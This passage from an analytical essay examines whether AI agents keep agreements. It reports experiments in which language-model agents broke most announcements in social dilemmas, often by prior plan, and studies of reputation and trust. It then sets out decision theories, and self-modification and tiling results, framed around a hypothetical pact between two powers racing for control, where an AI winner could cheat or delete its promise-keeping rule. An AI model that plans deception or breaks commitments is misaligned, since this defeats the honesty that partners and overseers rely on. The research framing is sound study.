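| Tragedy of the Commons | Everyone gets nothing if the total catch is too large | 74% | 54% | 10% |
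| Volunteer's Dilemma | One agent must give up a small gain or all suffer a loss | 29% | 62% | 66% |
| Public Goods | Contributions help the group but cost the contributor | 26% | 20% | 88% |
| Weakest Link | Effort is costly and the reward depends on the lowest effort | 15% | 0% | 25% |

GPT-5.2 broke between 15.3% and 96.7% of its announcements, depending on the game. The range was 0% to 61.9% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 10.2% to 98.6% for Llama-4-Maverick. No model was the most reliable in every game. Claude Opus 4.6 kept every announcement in the Weakest Link but broke most of them in the Volunteer's Dilemma. A partner would need a model's record in similar situations, because its overall average would be a poor guide.

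Breaking an announcement did not always harm the other agents. In the Diner's Dilemma, each agent gets 3 if all order the cheap dish and 2 if all order the expensive one. Agents running Llama-4-Maverick announced the expensive dish, ordered the cheap one and earned 2.99 on average. GPT-5.2 agents broke their announcements almost as often, but they announced the cheap dish, ordered the expensive one and earned 2. Anyone who knew Llama-4-Maverick's habit could have predicted its orders almost perfectly by reversing its announcements.

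The rate at which models broke their announcements also changed over time in some games. GPT-5.2's rate in the Volunteer's Dilemma rose from 10% in the first round to 38% in the sixth and ended at 33%. Llama-4-Maverick's rate in the Weakest Link fell from 72% to 10%. In the Diner's Dilemma, GPT-5.2 broke at least 90% of its announcements in every round.

More honest announcements did not necessarily mean more cooperation. All the Claude Opus 4.6 agents broke their announcements in the first round of the Diner's Dilemma, but only 6% did in the second, and the rate then stayed between 12% and 28%. Their payoffs remained at about 2 because they kept ordering the expensive dish but now announced it. In the Public Goods game, their rate of broken announcements fell from 100% to 8%, and their average payoff rose from 5 to 6.07, out of a possible 7.5 with full cooperation. GPT-5.2's rate fell similarly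 in that game, but by the end its agents were earning about 5, the payoff when nobody contributes.

Reputation models predict that selfish agents will keep their word early and break it near the end, but several of these results show the reverse. The published prompts do not mention the number of rounds, so the agents may have had no last round to plan for, but that does not explain why so many broke their first announcements. More likely, they did not consider how those announcements would affect their reputation.

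### Planned deception and mismatched partners

Shi and colleagues counted a broken announcement as premeditated if the agent's private plan had named a different action. In the conditions with the most broken announcements, more than 90% were premeditated. The main exception was GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where only 4.5% were, so when it broke an announcement, it had usually changed its plan after hearing the others.

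Mixing models produced large differences in payoffs. In the Diner's Dilemma, a single Llama-4-Maverick agent that announced first earned 0.82 per round among four GPT-5.2 agents, which earned 2.37 each. Among four Claude Opus 4.6 agents, it earned 0.02 while they earned 2.62. When it announced last, its payoffs fell to 0.23 and −0.10, respectively. There was no such gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, because both ordered the expensive dish in every round.

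Shi and colleagues attribute the gaps to different readings of an announcement. They argue that Llama-4-Maverick treated announcements as commitments to coordinate on, while the other two models treated them as cheap talk, meaning messages that cost nothing and bind nobody. This explanation fits Llama-4-Maverick's losses, but it is harder to reconcile with the groups made up entirely of Llama-4-Maverick agents, which ordered the cheap dish after hearing each other announce the expensive one. The model may simply have tended to order the cheap dish. Earnings also depended on the composition of the group. Two Llama-4-Maverick agents playing with three GPT-5.2 agents earned 2.85 more per round than the GPT-5.2 agents did.

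A payoff gap can arise without exploitation. The paper's text describes the gaps in the El Farol Bar game as below 0.40, but its full results include one of 8.51, between a Claude Opus 4.6 agent and four Llama-4-Maverick agents. The Llama agents nearly always stayed at home and got nothing, so the Claude agent could go to the bar without taking anything from them.

The experiment is probably weak evidence of how often these models would break a real agreement. The announcements were free and non-binding, and the agents had instructions to maximise their own payoffs. The planning prompt had separate questions about what each agent would do and what it would say, which may have suggested that the two could differ. The private plans are the models' own reports and may not reflect what produced their actions. Developers have since released newer models.

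In a companion experiment, *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told nine models that they had made announcements they had not actually chosen. The experiment used one-round versions of the same games and covered every possible announcement. The models departed from these announcements in 56.6% of scenarios on average, ranging from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. They did so 72.9% of the time when they could gain without harming the group, and 38.4% of the time when their gain came at the group's expense. Most models showed little or no awareness in their written reasoning that they were breaking a promise.

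The 56.6% figure is less alarming when compared with chance. An agent that ignored its assigned announcement would still match it half the time in the three games with two actions, and one time in six in the three games with six actions. Averaged across the six games, it would break about two-thirds of its announcements. The models' average is somewhat lower, so the announcements seem to have influenced them a little. GPT-5-mini's rate of 66.7% is what one would expect if it ignored them.

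### When a good record is not rewarded

A reputation is useful only if partners respond to it. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of sustaining cooperation in four games: the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, a trust game and the traveller's dilemma, in which two players gain by undercutting each other's price. It tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two configurations of Gemini 3 Flash, all instructed to maximise their own points.

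In one arrangement, the same agents met repeatedly. In another, agents changed partners each round and saw their new partner's recent actions. In a fuller version, they also saw how that partner's earlier partners had behaved. In the remaining arrangements, agents could delegate their choice to a mediator whose plan was public, or sign contracts that automatically transferred points between them depending on what each did. The agents proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on them.

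The payoffs below are scaled so that 0 is the result if everyone defects and 1 is the result if everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which the more successful models became more common over 1,000 steps. The reputation games did not allow such a simulation.

| Arrangement | Average payoff | After the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Single round, no mechanism | 0.07 | 0.02 |
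| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| New partners, with their own records | 0.32 | — |
| New partners, with their earlier partners' records too | 0.23 | — |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Theoretical limits do not explain these differences. Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, full records, mediators and contracts can each sustain cooperation in equilibrium, provided that, where play is repeated, the chance of another round is high enough. That chance was 80% in the experiment, comfortably above the minimum needed for the threat of permanent defection to sustain cooperation. But constant defection is also an equilibrium, so the agents still had to reach the cooperative one.

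In the reputation games, the language-model agents often cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history yet. Against partners who had just defected, they defected 80% to 100% of the time. Because the agents punished a bad reputation but did not reward a good one, their partners had little reason to build a good reputation.

Cooperation was lower when agents could also see how their partner's earlier partners had behaved, and it tended to fall as the history grew longer. Models may have difficulty using long records. A record can also be misleading, since an agent that defects to punish a defector looks like a defector itself unless others know the circumstances. Each combination of models had only three runs, so the averages are more reliable than the result for any single combination.

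### Knowing whom to trust and acting on it

*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) separated judging a partner from using that judgement, two abilities that the reputation games combine. Five agents negotiated 20 projects in a row. Each deal covered five issues, with four options per issue, and needed support from four of the five agents. One agent secretly wanted every negotiation to fail. There was always a deal that all four honest agents preferred to their outside options, and they could pass it without the saboteur's vote.

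Each negotiation lasted at most 15 rounds. The transcripts did not carry over to the next project, so an agent's trust scores for the others were its only memory of them. In one version, the agents reported good and bad behaviour and a formula turned these reports into a score. In its basic form, the formula is

trust = (good observations + 1) ÷ (all observations + 2),

so three good observations and one bad one give 4/6, or about 0.67. Older evidence gradually counts for less. In the other versions, the agents scored each other on five set measures or chose their own criteria.

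The main results are for agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast. Some groups included two hard bargainers, agents instructed to hold out for more than their outside options. In those groups, the agents gave the saboteur the lowest trust score in 82.5% to 100% of assessments by the fifth project. But agents that had only the trust scores did not reach significantly more agreements than agents without scores.

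Explicit advice on using the trust scores greatly increased Grok 4.1 Fast's agreement rate. In groups with only one hard bargainer, the rate rose from 45.5% without scores to 68.5% with scores and advice, whether the scores came from the formula or the agents' own criteria. With the same advice but every score fixed at 0.5, it was only 49%. When Sarker and colleagues gave advised agents the scores that unadvised agents had formed, the advised agents' agreement rate was 16.5 to 30.5 percentage points higher than the unadvised agents' rate. Most of the improvement therefore came from using the scores better rather than from judging partners more accurately.

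Gemini 2.5 Flash benefited less. When there were two hard bargainers, it identified the saboteur about 98% of the time using scores based on its own criteria, but its agreement rate was 47% with or without trust scores and advice. With one hard bargainer, the same scores and advice raised its agreement rate from 36.5% to 52.5%. The parties kept the same identities throughout, so these results do not show whether trust would last if someone retrained or renamed an agent.

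Many of the failures were near misses, in which one hard bargainer joined the saboteur in rejecting a deal that would have left every honest agent better off. When Gemini agents had trust scores and there were two hard bargainers, around 90% of the failed negotiations were near misses. The hard bargainer that rejected the deal usually knew who the saboteur was, but it recognized in only 0.8% of cases that the saboteur's rejection made its own vote decisive.

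## Whether a later self has reason to keep an earlier self's agreement

Repetition and reputation give an agent a reason to keep its word only while it still needs its partners. In the pact to share power, the winner ends up with 10,000 units and owes half of them to a loser that can no longer hurt it. Suppose the winner cares only about its own resources. It signed the pact because it might have lost. Philosophers and decision theorists disagree about whether this earlier reason for signing gives it any reason to hand over the units now.

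### Plans that a later self won't follow

The problem also arises for a single person. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked whether people who choose the plan they judge best for their future will follow it if they can reconsider, even when everything turns out as they expected. He found that they generally won't. Such people are dynamically inconsistent, meaning that they no longer judge the plan best when the time comes to carry it out.

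Strotz traced this to the way people discount the future. Suppose an agent gives a weight of 1 to payoffs now, 0.5 to payoffs one round away and 0.45 to payoffs two rounds away. It can pay 60 units in the next round to receive 100 in the round after that. Today, the plan is worth

0.45 × 100 − 0.5 × 60 = 15.

By the next round, the payment is immediate and the reward is one round away, so the plan is worth

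0.5 × 100 − 60 = −10,

and the agent drops it. Strotz showed that an agent can count on following its plans only if it discounts at a constant rate, so that each extra round of delay reduces the weight by the same proportion. The discount factor δ in the repeated games works this way.

Strotz described two remedies. The first is precommitment, in which the agent removes the later option or attaches a penalty to it. Strotz took his salary in twelve monthly payments instead of nine, although he could have used the interest. The second is consistent planning, in which the agent considers only plans that it will follow. Suppose the agent in the example could instead pay 20 units to receive 45. This plan is worth 10.25 today and still worth 2.5 in the next round, so the agent will go through with it. A consistent planner therefore chooses the smaller plan, and would give up as much as 4.75 today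 for a device that bound it to the larger one. Strotz thought people don't bind themselves more often because they are unsure what they will want and what opportunities they will have.

Neither remedy gives the later self a reason to follow the original plan. Even if the winner of the race for power discounts at a constant rate, it would prefer to break the pact because it has learned that it won. Two consistent planners who foresaw this would never sign the pact.

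### A ride home and a vial of toxin

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines a man whose car breaks down in a desert at midnight. He offers the only other driver a large reward for taking him home, but he can't pay until they get there. He can't lie convincingly, and he is "never self-denying", Parfit's term for someone who never does what he believes will be worse for himself.

Suppose the ride is worth 1,000 units to him and the reward would cost him 100. Once he is home, paying would gain him nothing, so he wouldn't pay. He knows this, and his blushes or tone of voice reveal it to the driver. She leaves him there for the night, and he gets nothing instead of a net 900.

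Parfit argues that the man can't simply decide to pay, even though that decision would get him home, because nobody can decide to do what they know they won't do. To make that decision, he must believe that he will be willing to act against his own interests when the time comes, so he must already be a different sort of person.

In the desert case, someone else is owed money, but nobody is in *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka 1983). A billionaire shows a woman a toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay her $1 million if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A reliable brain scanner will check her intention, and the money will be in her account by 10 a.m. She is free to change her mind after that.

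At first, she plans to form the intention, collect the money and not drink the toxin. But someone with that plan doesn't intend to drink it. She then considers really drinking it, since $1 million is well worth a day's illness. But by the afternoon she will either have the money or not, and drinking will only make her ill. She knows she will have no reason to drink, so she can't form the intention. The contract forbids remedies such as hiring a hypnotist or promising her fortune to a political party she hates if she fails to drink.

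Kavka concludes that people can't intend whatever they like, just as they can't believe whatever they like. An intention rests on reasons for the action, and someone offered $1 million to intend to drink the toxin has a reason to intend to drink it but no reason to drink it. *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* describes a popular version of this explanation, in which the $1 million is the wrong kind of reason for the intention because it is not a reason to drink.

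### Choosing afresh at each point

The winner, the hitchhiker and the woman with the toxin all benefit from being agents that will later do something costly. On the simplest view of rational choice, that earlier benefit is no reason to do the costly thing when the time comes. An agent should choose afresh at each point by comparing the results it can still bring about. The pact insured the winner against losing, but the race is over and handing over 5,000 units won't give it any more protection, so on this view the winner should keep everything.

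An obvious objection is that always choosing this way serves an agent badly even by its own standards. It spends the night in the desert, and nobody will sign a pact with it. Parfit accepts this but denies that it refutes the view. He argues that an agent that wants the best for itself should also choose its dispositions with that aim, so the hitchhiker should make himself trustworthy if he can, and would then pay the driver. In Parfit's view, the payment would still be irrational, even though becoming trustworthy was rational.

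Parfit calls this "rational irrationality" and defends it with an example he credits to Schelling. An armed robber threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless the man opens his safe, and will probably kill the whole family even if he does. The man swallows a drug that makes him briefly insane. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber can only flee. It is rational for the man to take the drug, even though the mad things he does afterwards are irrational.

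On this view, the two powers can still have their pact if each turns itself, before the race ends, into an agent that will share. The pact then holds only if that change lasts. Parfit considers people who could become trustworthy only by believing that it is rational to keep promises even when doing so is worse for them. They might have to hire hypnotists to give them this belief and then make them forget how they got it, because few people can keep a belief they know they acquired only because it was useful. A winner with plenty of time to examine its own reasoning, and perhaps the ability to alter itself, might well find out where its belief came from.

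### Gauthier's constrained maximisation

David Gauthier hoped to show that keeping the agreement is rational. MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* outlines the argument of his book *Morals by Agreement* in two steps. First, it is rational to become a constrained maximiser, an agent disposed to act morally towards others with the same disposition, because this brings the agent the highest utility it can realistically get in dealing with them. Second, it is rational for an agent with this disposition to act on it. The winner should therefore hand over half if the loser would have done the same.

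Parfit's objection to the first step was that seeming trustworthy while secretly breaking promises would be even better. Parfit (2001) later recounted Gauthier's reply that people are too translucent for this, because they can't always hide their intentions while negotiating.

In the power-sharing case, even slight translucency is enough. With the even odds and logarithmic utilities used earlier, a cheat that wins gains 0.30 by keeping everything. But if its partner sees through it and refuses the pact, the cheat forgoes 3.70 whenever it loses. If its partner would detect it with probability x and would never mistake an honest agent for a cheat, honesty is the better disposition when

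3.70x > 0.30,

or when x is more than about 8%. For less risk-averse agents, whose utility is the square root of their resources, the figure is 42%.

The second step is harder to defend. Parfit imagines two people on a desert island. One has a bomb and always carries out his threats, and he uses this to enslave the other. She frees herself by becoming someone who visibly ignores threats, but to do so she must come to believe that ignoring them is always rational. The change is a good gamble, because he has no reason to threaten her if he knows she will ignore him. One day he forgets this and threatens to blow them both up unless she gives him a coconut. She refuses and they both die. Parfit argues that her refusal was plainly irrational, even though it was rational to acquire the disposition that led to it. If he is right, the benefits of a disposition cannot show that every act it leads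 to is rational.

A defender of Gauthier could narrow the claim and say that an agent should carry out a commitment only if doing so leaves it better off than if it had never made the commitment. On this version, the hitchhiker should pay, because he ends up with 900 instead of nothing. The woman on the island should hand over the coconut, because she would be alive, though enslaved, if she had never made her commitment.

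But this narrower rule releases the winner from the pact. If the pact had no effect on who won, the winner would have had 10,000 units without it and will have only 5,000 if it pays, so only the loser is better off for having signed. The broad version of Gauthier's view therefore holds the winner to the pact but also supports dying over a coconut, while the narrow version cannot support any bargain that must leave somebody worse off once the outcome is known, including insurance and bets.

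The toxin puzzle raises the same difficulty. In *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, Levy rejects two arguments for the claim that drinking the toxin is rational because intending to drink it is rational. One is Gauthier's, and the other appeals to a promise to oneself. Kavka had already noted that such a promise would help only someone who took pride in never releasing herself from one. Mele (1996), in *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle*, also criticised Gauthier's and Edward McClennen's answers to the puzzle.

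### McClennen's resolute choice

McClennen proposes resolute choice, in which an agent settles on a plan and carries it out because it is the plan, even at points where it would otherwise prefer something else. A resolute agent can therefore avoid using Strotz's commitment devices, and it can carry out good plans that a consistent planner has to reject.

The philosopher Johanna Thoma gives an example in which both the earlier and the later self would gain. Someone is invited to a conference in a beautiful city but has deadlines to meet. She would like to go and work in the evenings, but expects that once she is there she will prefer the beach. Suppose her earlier and later selves value the options as follows:

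| Option | Earlier self | Later self |
|---|---|---|
| Go and work in the evenings | 10 | 7 |
| Stay at home | 6 | 4 |
| Go and enjoy the city | 3 | 10 |

A consistent planner stays at home because she knows that if she went, she would end up at the beach. But her earlier and later selves would both rather she went and worked than stayed at home. The resolute plan therefore looks like a bargain between them, in which the earlier self agrees to go and the later self agrees to work.

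Thoma doubts that the later self has any reason to keep such a bargain. If the two selves are like different people, the earlier one made the plan without consulting the later one, who didn't yet exist. It is as if a neighbour had harvested your field while you were asleep. You might return the favour out of kindness, but you wouldn't owe it. If the two selves are the same person, she has changed her mind, and nobody still wants her to work. People are normally free to revise their plans when they change their minds.

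The second half of this objection doesn't apply to the pact, because the loser is a separate party that agreed to the terms and still wants its 5,000 units. The first half applies better, since the winner can say that it never agreed to anything and that an earlier self signed on its behalf. A resolute agent could reply that the loser dealt with it as a single agent, and that it would have claimed its own half if it had lost. But this reply appeals to fairness, which the winner in this case doesn't care about.

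The argument from mutual benefit is also weaker for the winner than for the conference-goer. The conference-goer's later self would rather go and work than have stayed at home, while the winner would rather have had no pact at all. McClennen's idea can still cover the winner's case if a good plan only needs to have been best when the agent adopted it, but then we can no longer say that the later self gains from keeping its side.

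It is also unclear whether resoluteness is an ability or a standard of rationality. If it is an ability, an agent can commit itself to a plan by an act of will, with very little effort, and even someone who thinks agents should choose afresh would advise doing so. If it is a standard, its defenders still have to explain why an agent that could easily depart from the plan would be wrong to do so.

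### Updateless decision theory

LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, a reference page on the forum where Wei Dai first described the theory in 2009, gives an explanation that doesn't depend on the later self gaining anything. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each observation the agent might make. An updateless agent picks the policy with the highest expected utility according to its prior, the beliefs it held before making those observations, and then does whatever the policy prescribes. If π is a policy and U is utility, it chooses π to

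maximise E[U | π].

The two most common decision theories evaluate actions using the agent's current beliefs. Causal decision theory compares what each available action would cause, while evidential decision theory compares what the agent should expect on learning that it had taken each action.

The difference is clearest in a case called counterfactual mugging. Omega, a very reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $100, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The agent knows all this, sees that the coin has landed tails, and must decide whether to pay.

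An agent that uses its current beliefs refuses, because paying would cost $10 and bring nothing. An updateless agent compares the policies as they looked before the toss. A policy of paying is worth

0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45,

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing, so it pays. Omega doesn't need to be perfect. If it is right with probability a whichever policy the agent has, paying is better when

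50a − 5 > 50(1 − a),

which requires only that a be above 55%.

Agents that refuse to pay when the coin lands tails would often have liked to commit to paying beforehand. According to LessWrong, an evidential agent would typically commit at any time before it saw the coin. A causal agent would commit only before Omega scanned it to make the prediction, because after the scan a commitment could no longer cause Omega to pay. An updateless agent acts as if it had already made every commitment of this kind.

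The agent might also have a reason to pay if Omega predicts by simulating it, because it could then be the simulation. If it is, paying would cost it no real money and would bring the original $100. An agent that cared about the original's money should pay if it thought the chance of being the simulation was more than 1 in 11. But this reasoning wouldn't apply to the loser of the race for power unless the other side had also made its prediction by simulation.

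The winner's situation is more like counterfactual mugging than like the hitchhiker's. An agent that pays when the coin lands tails is $10 worse off than if it had never met Omega, and its reason to pay is the gain it would have received if the coin had landed heads. Before the race, a policy of sharing was worth 3.70 to each side and a fight for everything was worth 2. An updateless winner therefore hands over half, provided the other side would have refused the pact, or kept everything after winning, if it had expected this winner to keep everything.

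Without that proviso, updatelessness is no guarantee of honesty. Suppose the other side would sign and keep its word whatever it expected. A policy of signing, sharing when the other side wins and keeping everything otherwise is worth

0.5 × 4.00 + 0.5 × 3.70 = 3.85,

more than the 3.70 from keeping the pact. An updateless agent would then cheat as readily as any other. The same reasoning also supports costly threats. LessWrong gives the example of Alice, who vows to hunt Bob down if he steals from her. If few people steal from those who carry out such vows, she should carry hers out on the rare occasion when somebody does.

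The theory evaluates whole policies because choosing each action separately can lead to a worse outcome. In LessWrong's example, an agent sees the result of a coin toss and chooses between $10 and $20, but gets nothing if it would have chosen differently after the opposite result. Under Dai's first version of the theory, the agent considered one action at a time, so if it expected to choose $10 after the other result, it might choose $10 after this one as well. Under the revised version, the agent compares whole policies and always picks $20. A party to the pact likewise needs to judge the whole policy of handing over half after a win and receiving half after a loss.

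### The earlier self as another agent

DiGiovanni denies that a later self has any special reason to do what an earlier self would have chosen. He adopts Hedden's view of time-slice rationality, in which the basic decision-maker is an agent-moment, an agent at the time of one decision. Two moments of the same agent may share values but have different evidence, and there is no neutral standpoint for deciding which evidence should count. An earlier moment matters to a later one only as another agent it might need to coordinate with. Strotz came close to this view when he called the individual over time "an infinity of individuals".

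DiGiovanni develops the point with a case similar to the hitchhiker's. A predictor puts $1 million in a transparent box if it expects an agent to take that box and leave a smaller sum in another. The agent sees both sums and can take both. Its earlier self would have wanted it to take only the $1 million. But DiGiovanni argues that merely intending this doesn't bind the later self, any more than endorsing a social norm obliges others to follow it. The later self wants the $1 million, but the money is already in the box, and leaving the smaller sum won't make it more likely to be there.

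Defenders of updatelessness reply that the agent is choosing a policy, and that a policy of leaving the smaller sum makes more money. DiGiovanni answers that this policy makes more only on average over possibilities that the later self has ruled out. Counting those possibilities anyway assumes that the agent should be updateless, which is what the argument was meant to show.

DiGiovanni also discusses Carlsmith's question about the hitchhiker. In the desert, the hitchhiker would gladly rig a bomb to blow off his own arm if he failed to pay in the city, so why not skip the bomb and just pay? DiGiovanni compares this to the case of a mother who finds her son safe in the city with the driver. She cares about her son's survival as much as he does. The driver, who is too frail to harm anyone, demands that she burn $5. She has no reason to do it, and on the time-slice view her son's later self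 has no more reason to pay.

The comparison leaves out part of the original case, because the driver's decision to help depended on a prediction about the son, not his mother. If the driver had helped only because he expected her to burn the money, many people would feel some pull towards burning it. DiGiovanni could still reply that the son is now safe whatever she does. The two sides are judging success from different moments. Agents that pay are rescued more often, but among agents already rescued, those that don't pay are better off. Counting up winnings can't settle which of these comparisons matters.

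DiGiovanni thinks that an earlier self should bind a later one if it really can, and that it might even be sensible to talk oneself into believing that updatelessness is rational. He accepts that people influence their later selves all the time. For example, someone who has promised to keep a friend's secret will usually feel guilty about telling it. But he worries that people will mistake an intention for a commitment and make sacrifices without getting the benefits of having been bound.

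If either power merely resolves to share when it wins, its later leaders will face the choice with new information and perhaps without the people who made the resolution. Time-slice rationality implies that their predecessors' approval gives them no reason to keep the pact, though it doesn't imply that they will break it. The pact is reliable only if something has changed what those leaders want or can do.

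### Which beliefs to be updateless from

Even an agent that accepts updatelessness has to settle which prior to use. It has held different beliefs at different times, and they can recommend different policies. Suppose one side gave itself an even chance of winning when it signed the pact, but new research later raised that to 95%, and it then won. By its beliefs at signing, sharing was worth 3.70 and the gamble 2, so it should hand over half. By its later beliefs, the gamble was worth

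0.95 × 4 = 3.80,

so it should have left the pact as soon as the research came in. Both calculations ignore the fact that it won, but they disagree about whether it should share.

An agent that commits to a policy before it has thought much may be bound by mistakes that any later self could correct. But each time it lets new information change the policy, it gives up some of its ability to keep bargains about that information. No general rule determines how much new information should change the policy. Two updateless agents with different priors may also commit to incompatible policies.

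The problem is worse when the uncertainty is about a question that reasoning alone can settle. If counterfactual mugging is played with the trillionth digit of pi instead of a coin, an agent that is updateless only about events in the world would calculate the digit and refuse to pay, because the other outcome was never possible. The same problem arises in the deal where Ben owes Ava all 50 of his units if a moral theory turns out to be correct. Ben pays only if he is also updateless about the results of his own reasoning.

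Whether he pays also depends on a small difference in his beliefs. When he signed, he gave the theory a 10% chance, and the deal was worth only 0.4 units to him. If he instead uses his beliefs from a moment when he gave the theory an 11% chance, his expected holdings under the deal were 0.89 × (50 + 6) = 49.84. That is less than the 50 he started with, so the best policy was not to make the deal.

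Parties to an explicit agreement can reasonably judge it by the beliefs each held at signing, since those beliefs led them to accept the terms, and they can write the odds into the agreement. This would settle most disputes between parties who are already willing to be bound. But updateless decision theory doesn't imply that they should use those beliefs. An agent whose design fixes its prior at some other date may keep some of its agreements and break others, and its partner would need to know that date to tell which.

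### Why the other party has to know

Even if one of these arguments succeeds and the winner has a reason to share, that helps the agents reach a pact only if the other side can tell beforehand that the winner would share. If the other side mistakes an honest agent for a cheat and refuses to sign, the honest agent is left with the gamble, worth 2. If it mistakes a cheat for an honest agent, the cheat gets 3.85. The hitchhiker's honesty gets him home only because the driver can read it in his face, and Kavka's billionaire uses a brain scanner to detect intentions.

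The other side may not need much confidence that its partner will share before it signs. A side that will keep the agreement gives up 0.30 if it wins and gains 3.70 if it loses to a partner that shares. If each side is equally likely to win, it should sign if it thinks the chance that its partner will share is above about 8%. With the square-root utilities, the threshold would be 42%.

This willingness to take a chance undermines the incentive to be honest. Gauthier's argument relies on others excluding a suspected cheat, but a side desperate for insurance will sign with a partner it considers 90% likely to cheat, so being suspected does little harm to a cheat. The incentive returns if each side will share only with a partner it expects would have shared with it, because a cheat that lost to such a partner would get nothing.

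Conditional sharing requires each side to know how the other would behave after winning, when it would be far stronger than it has ever been. The promises a side kept while it still feared retaliation are weak evidence of this. Its claim to be updateless or resolute is also weak evidence, because a cheat would gain by claiming the same.

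## Self-modification and trust in successors

An agent that can rewrite itself before the race for power ends can probably do so again afterwards, so turning itself into one that will share if it wins may not settle these doubts.

Suppose one side adds a rule to its program that makes it hand over 5,000 of its 10,000 units if it wins. Once it has won, it will delete the rule if doing so uses fewer than 5,000 units, because it still cares only about its own resources. If it had instead changed its goals so that it wanted to keep the pact, it would have no reason to change them back.

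Whether a change lasts depends on which part of the agent it affects. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) divides a self-modifying agent into five parts: the hypotheses it can represent, its learning procedure, its memory, its reward, and a layer that accepts or rejects edits. Koch (2026), in *What does a system modify when it modifies itself?*, distinguishes a low-level rule, a rule that controls other rules, and the norm by which a system judges its own revisions. A promise written as a low-level rule lasts only while keeping it satisfies that norm.

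### Which changes can break an agreement

A change of goals can remove the reason for signing. Both sides wanted the pact because every tenfold increase in resources was worth the same to them. Suppose the winner now values every unit equally. By its new goals, the gamble was worth

0.5 × 10,000 + 0.5 × 1 = 5,000.5 units

and the pact only 5,000, so even an updateless winner would keep everything. A penalty can still restrain an agent whose goals have changed, provided the agent still wants what the penalty would take away.

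An agent that changes its decision rule can break the pact even if its goals stay the same. If an updateless winner starts choosing afresh at each point, it stops counting what it would have received had it lost, so it keeps everything.

An updateless agent can learn that it has won without changing its policy, because the policy already covers that observation. But if somebody replaces its prior with one that assigns a much higher probability to winning, the agent may refuse to share. An agent that keeps its word only because it fears retaliation may break the pact as soon as it decides that retaliation is unlikely.

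An agent that forgets the pact can break it by accident, and a copy of the terms would solve that problem. Deliberate forgetting is harder to prevent, because an agent that can't delete its rule for keeping promises might still be able to delete its memory of a promise.

### When an agent would leave its later self alone

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies when an agent that can change its own properties will keep them. In the paper, one agent-moment trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other, given the opportunity. A set of properties "tiles", a term taken from tiles repeating across a plane, if earlier agent-moments with these properties trust later ones and so do not want to remove the properties.

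A single property rarely persists from an agent to its successors on its own. A disposition to keep promises, for example, would need support from the agent's goals and decision rule, and those would have to persist too.

An agent that chooses afresh at each point does not tile, because before the race it would choose to modify its later self to share. An updateless agent should not need to bind itself this way. Demski and colleagues set out to prove this and report that they knew of no earlier published proof.

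### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

Early work on tiling concerned agents that act only on proof. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) found that such agents have difficulty approving successors that reason as they do.

Suppose an agent takes an action only if it can prove, from a set of axioms T, that the action honours the pact. The agent wants to hand control to a successor that follows the same rule. It can't foresee every action the successor will take, so it needs a general guarantee that whenever T proves that an action honours the pact, the action really does.

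Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, makes this guarantee impossible to obtain safely. If T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true", then T can also prove P. Let P be the claim that keeping all 10,000 units honours the pact. If an agent could use T to prove that every claim of this kind is true whenever T proves it, the agent could also prove P. It could prove the same claim about any other action, so it would approve of every action.

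The agent can avoid this by using stronger axioms that include the assumption that T is reliable, which lets it approve a successor that relies on T alone. But each successor must use weaker axioms than its predecessor. If the first agent has ten layers of such assumptions, its tenth successor has none left and cannot approve another of the same kind. A promise that depended on this chain of proofs would last for ten replacements.

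Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, and Demski and colleagues build on this by studying agents that maximise expected utility. In *seeking collaborators*, a call for people to join the project, Demski says he has lost interest in the proof-based approach. He thinks establishing safety properties of a system as a whole is more promising than requiring a proof for every action.

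### Why an updateless agent has no need to modify itself

Demski and colleagues represent an agent by its policy and count its memory as part of what it observes. A self-modifying action forces the agent to respond in a particular way to one or more observations, regardless of its policy. Each such action has a harmless counterpart that looks the same from the outside. For example, if a robot can rewire its circuits with a soldering iron, it can also pretend to do so.

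Any policy π that includes self-modification can then be converted into an effective policy, eff(π), that behaves the same way without self-modification. The conversion replaces each self-modifying action with its harmless counterpart and writes the forced responses directly into the policy.

Suppose an agent's policy is to sign the pact, install a lock that will force it to share, and keep everything if it wins. The lock overrides the last part, so the agent shares. Its effective policy is the same as that of an agent that signs, only pretends to install the lock, and shares if it wins.

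The proof needs one assumption, Policy Fairness, under which two policies with the same effective behaviour have the same expected utility. An agent's payoff can depend on what it does, but not on how it thinks or what hardware it runs on. Without some such assumption, no tiling result could hold, because an agent might receive lower utility simply for staying as it is.

The rest of the proof is short. Removing self-modification from a policy that no longer contains any changes nothing, so eff(eff(π)) = eff(π). The original policy and its effective version therefore have the same effective behaviour, and by Policy Fairness

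E[U | π] = E[U | eff(π)].

An updateless agent that picks its whole policy at once never strictly prefers to modify itself, because for every policy that includes self-modification, there is an equally good policy that doesn't.

The result does not rule out self-modification when the agent is indifferent to it. It also applies to whatever policy is best for the agent, even a dishonest one. An updateless agent whose best policy is to sign the pact and then cheat has no incentive to modify itself either.

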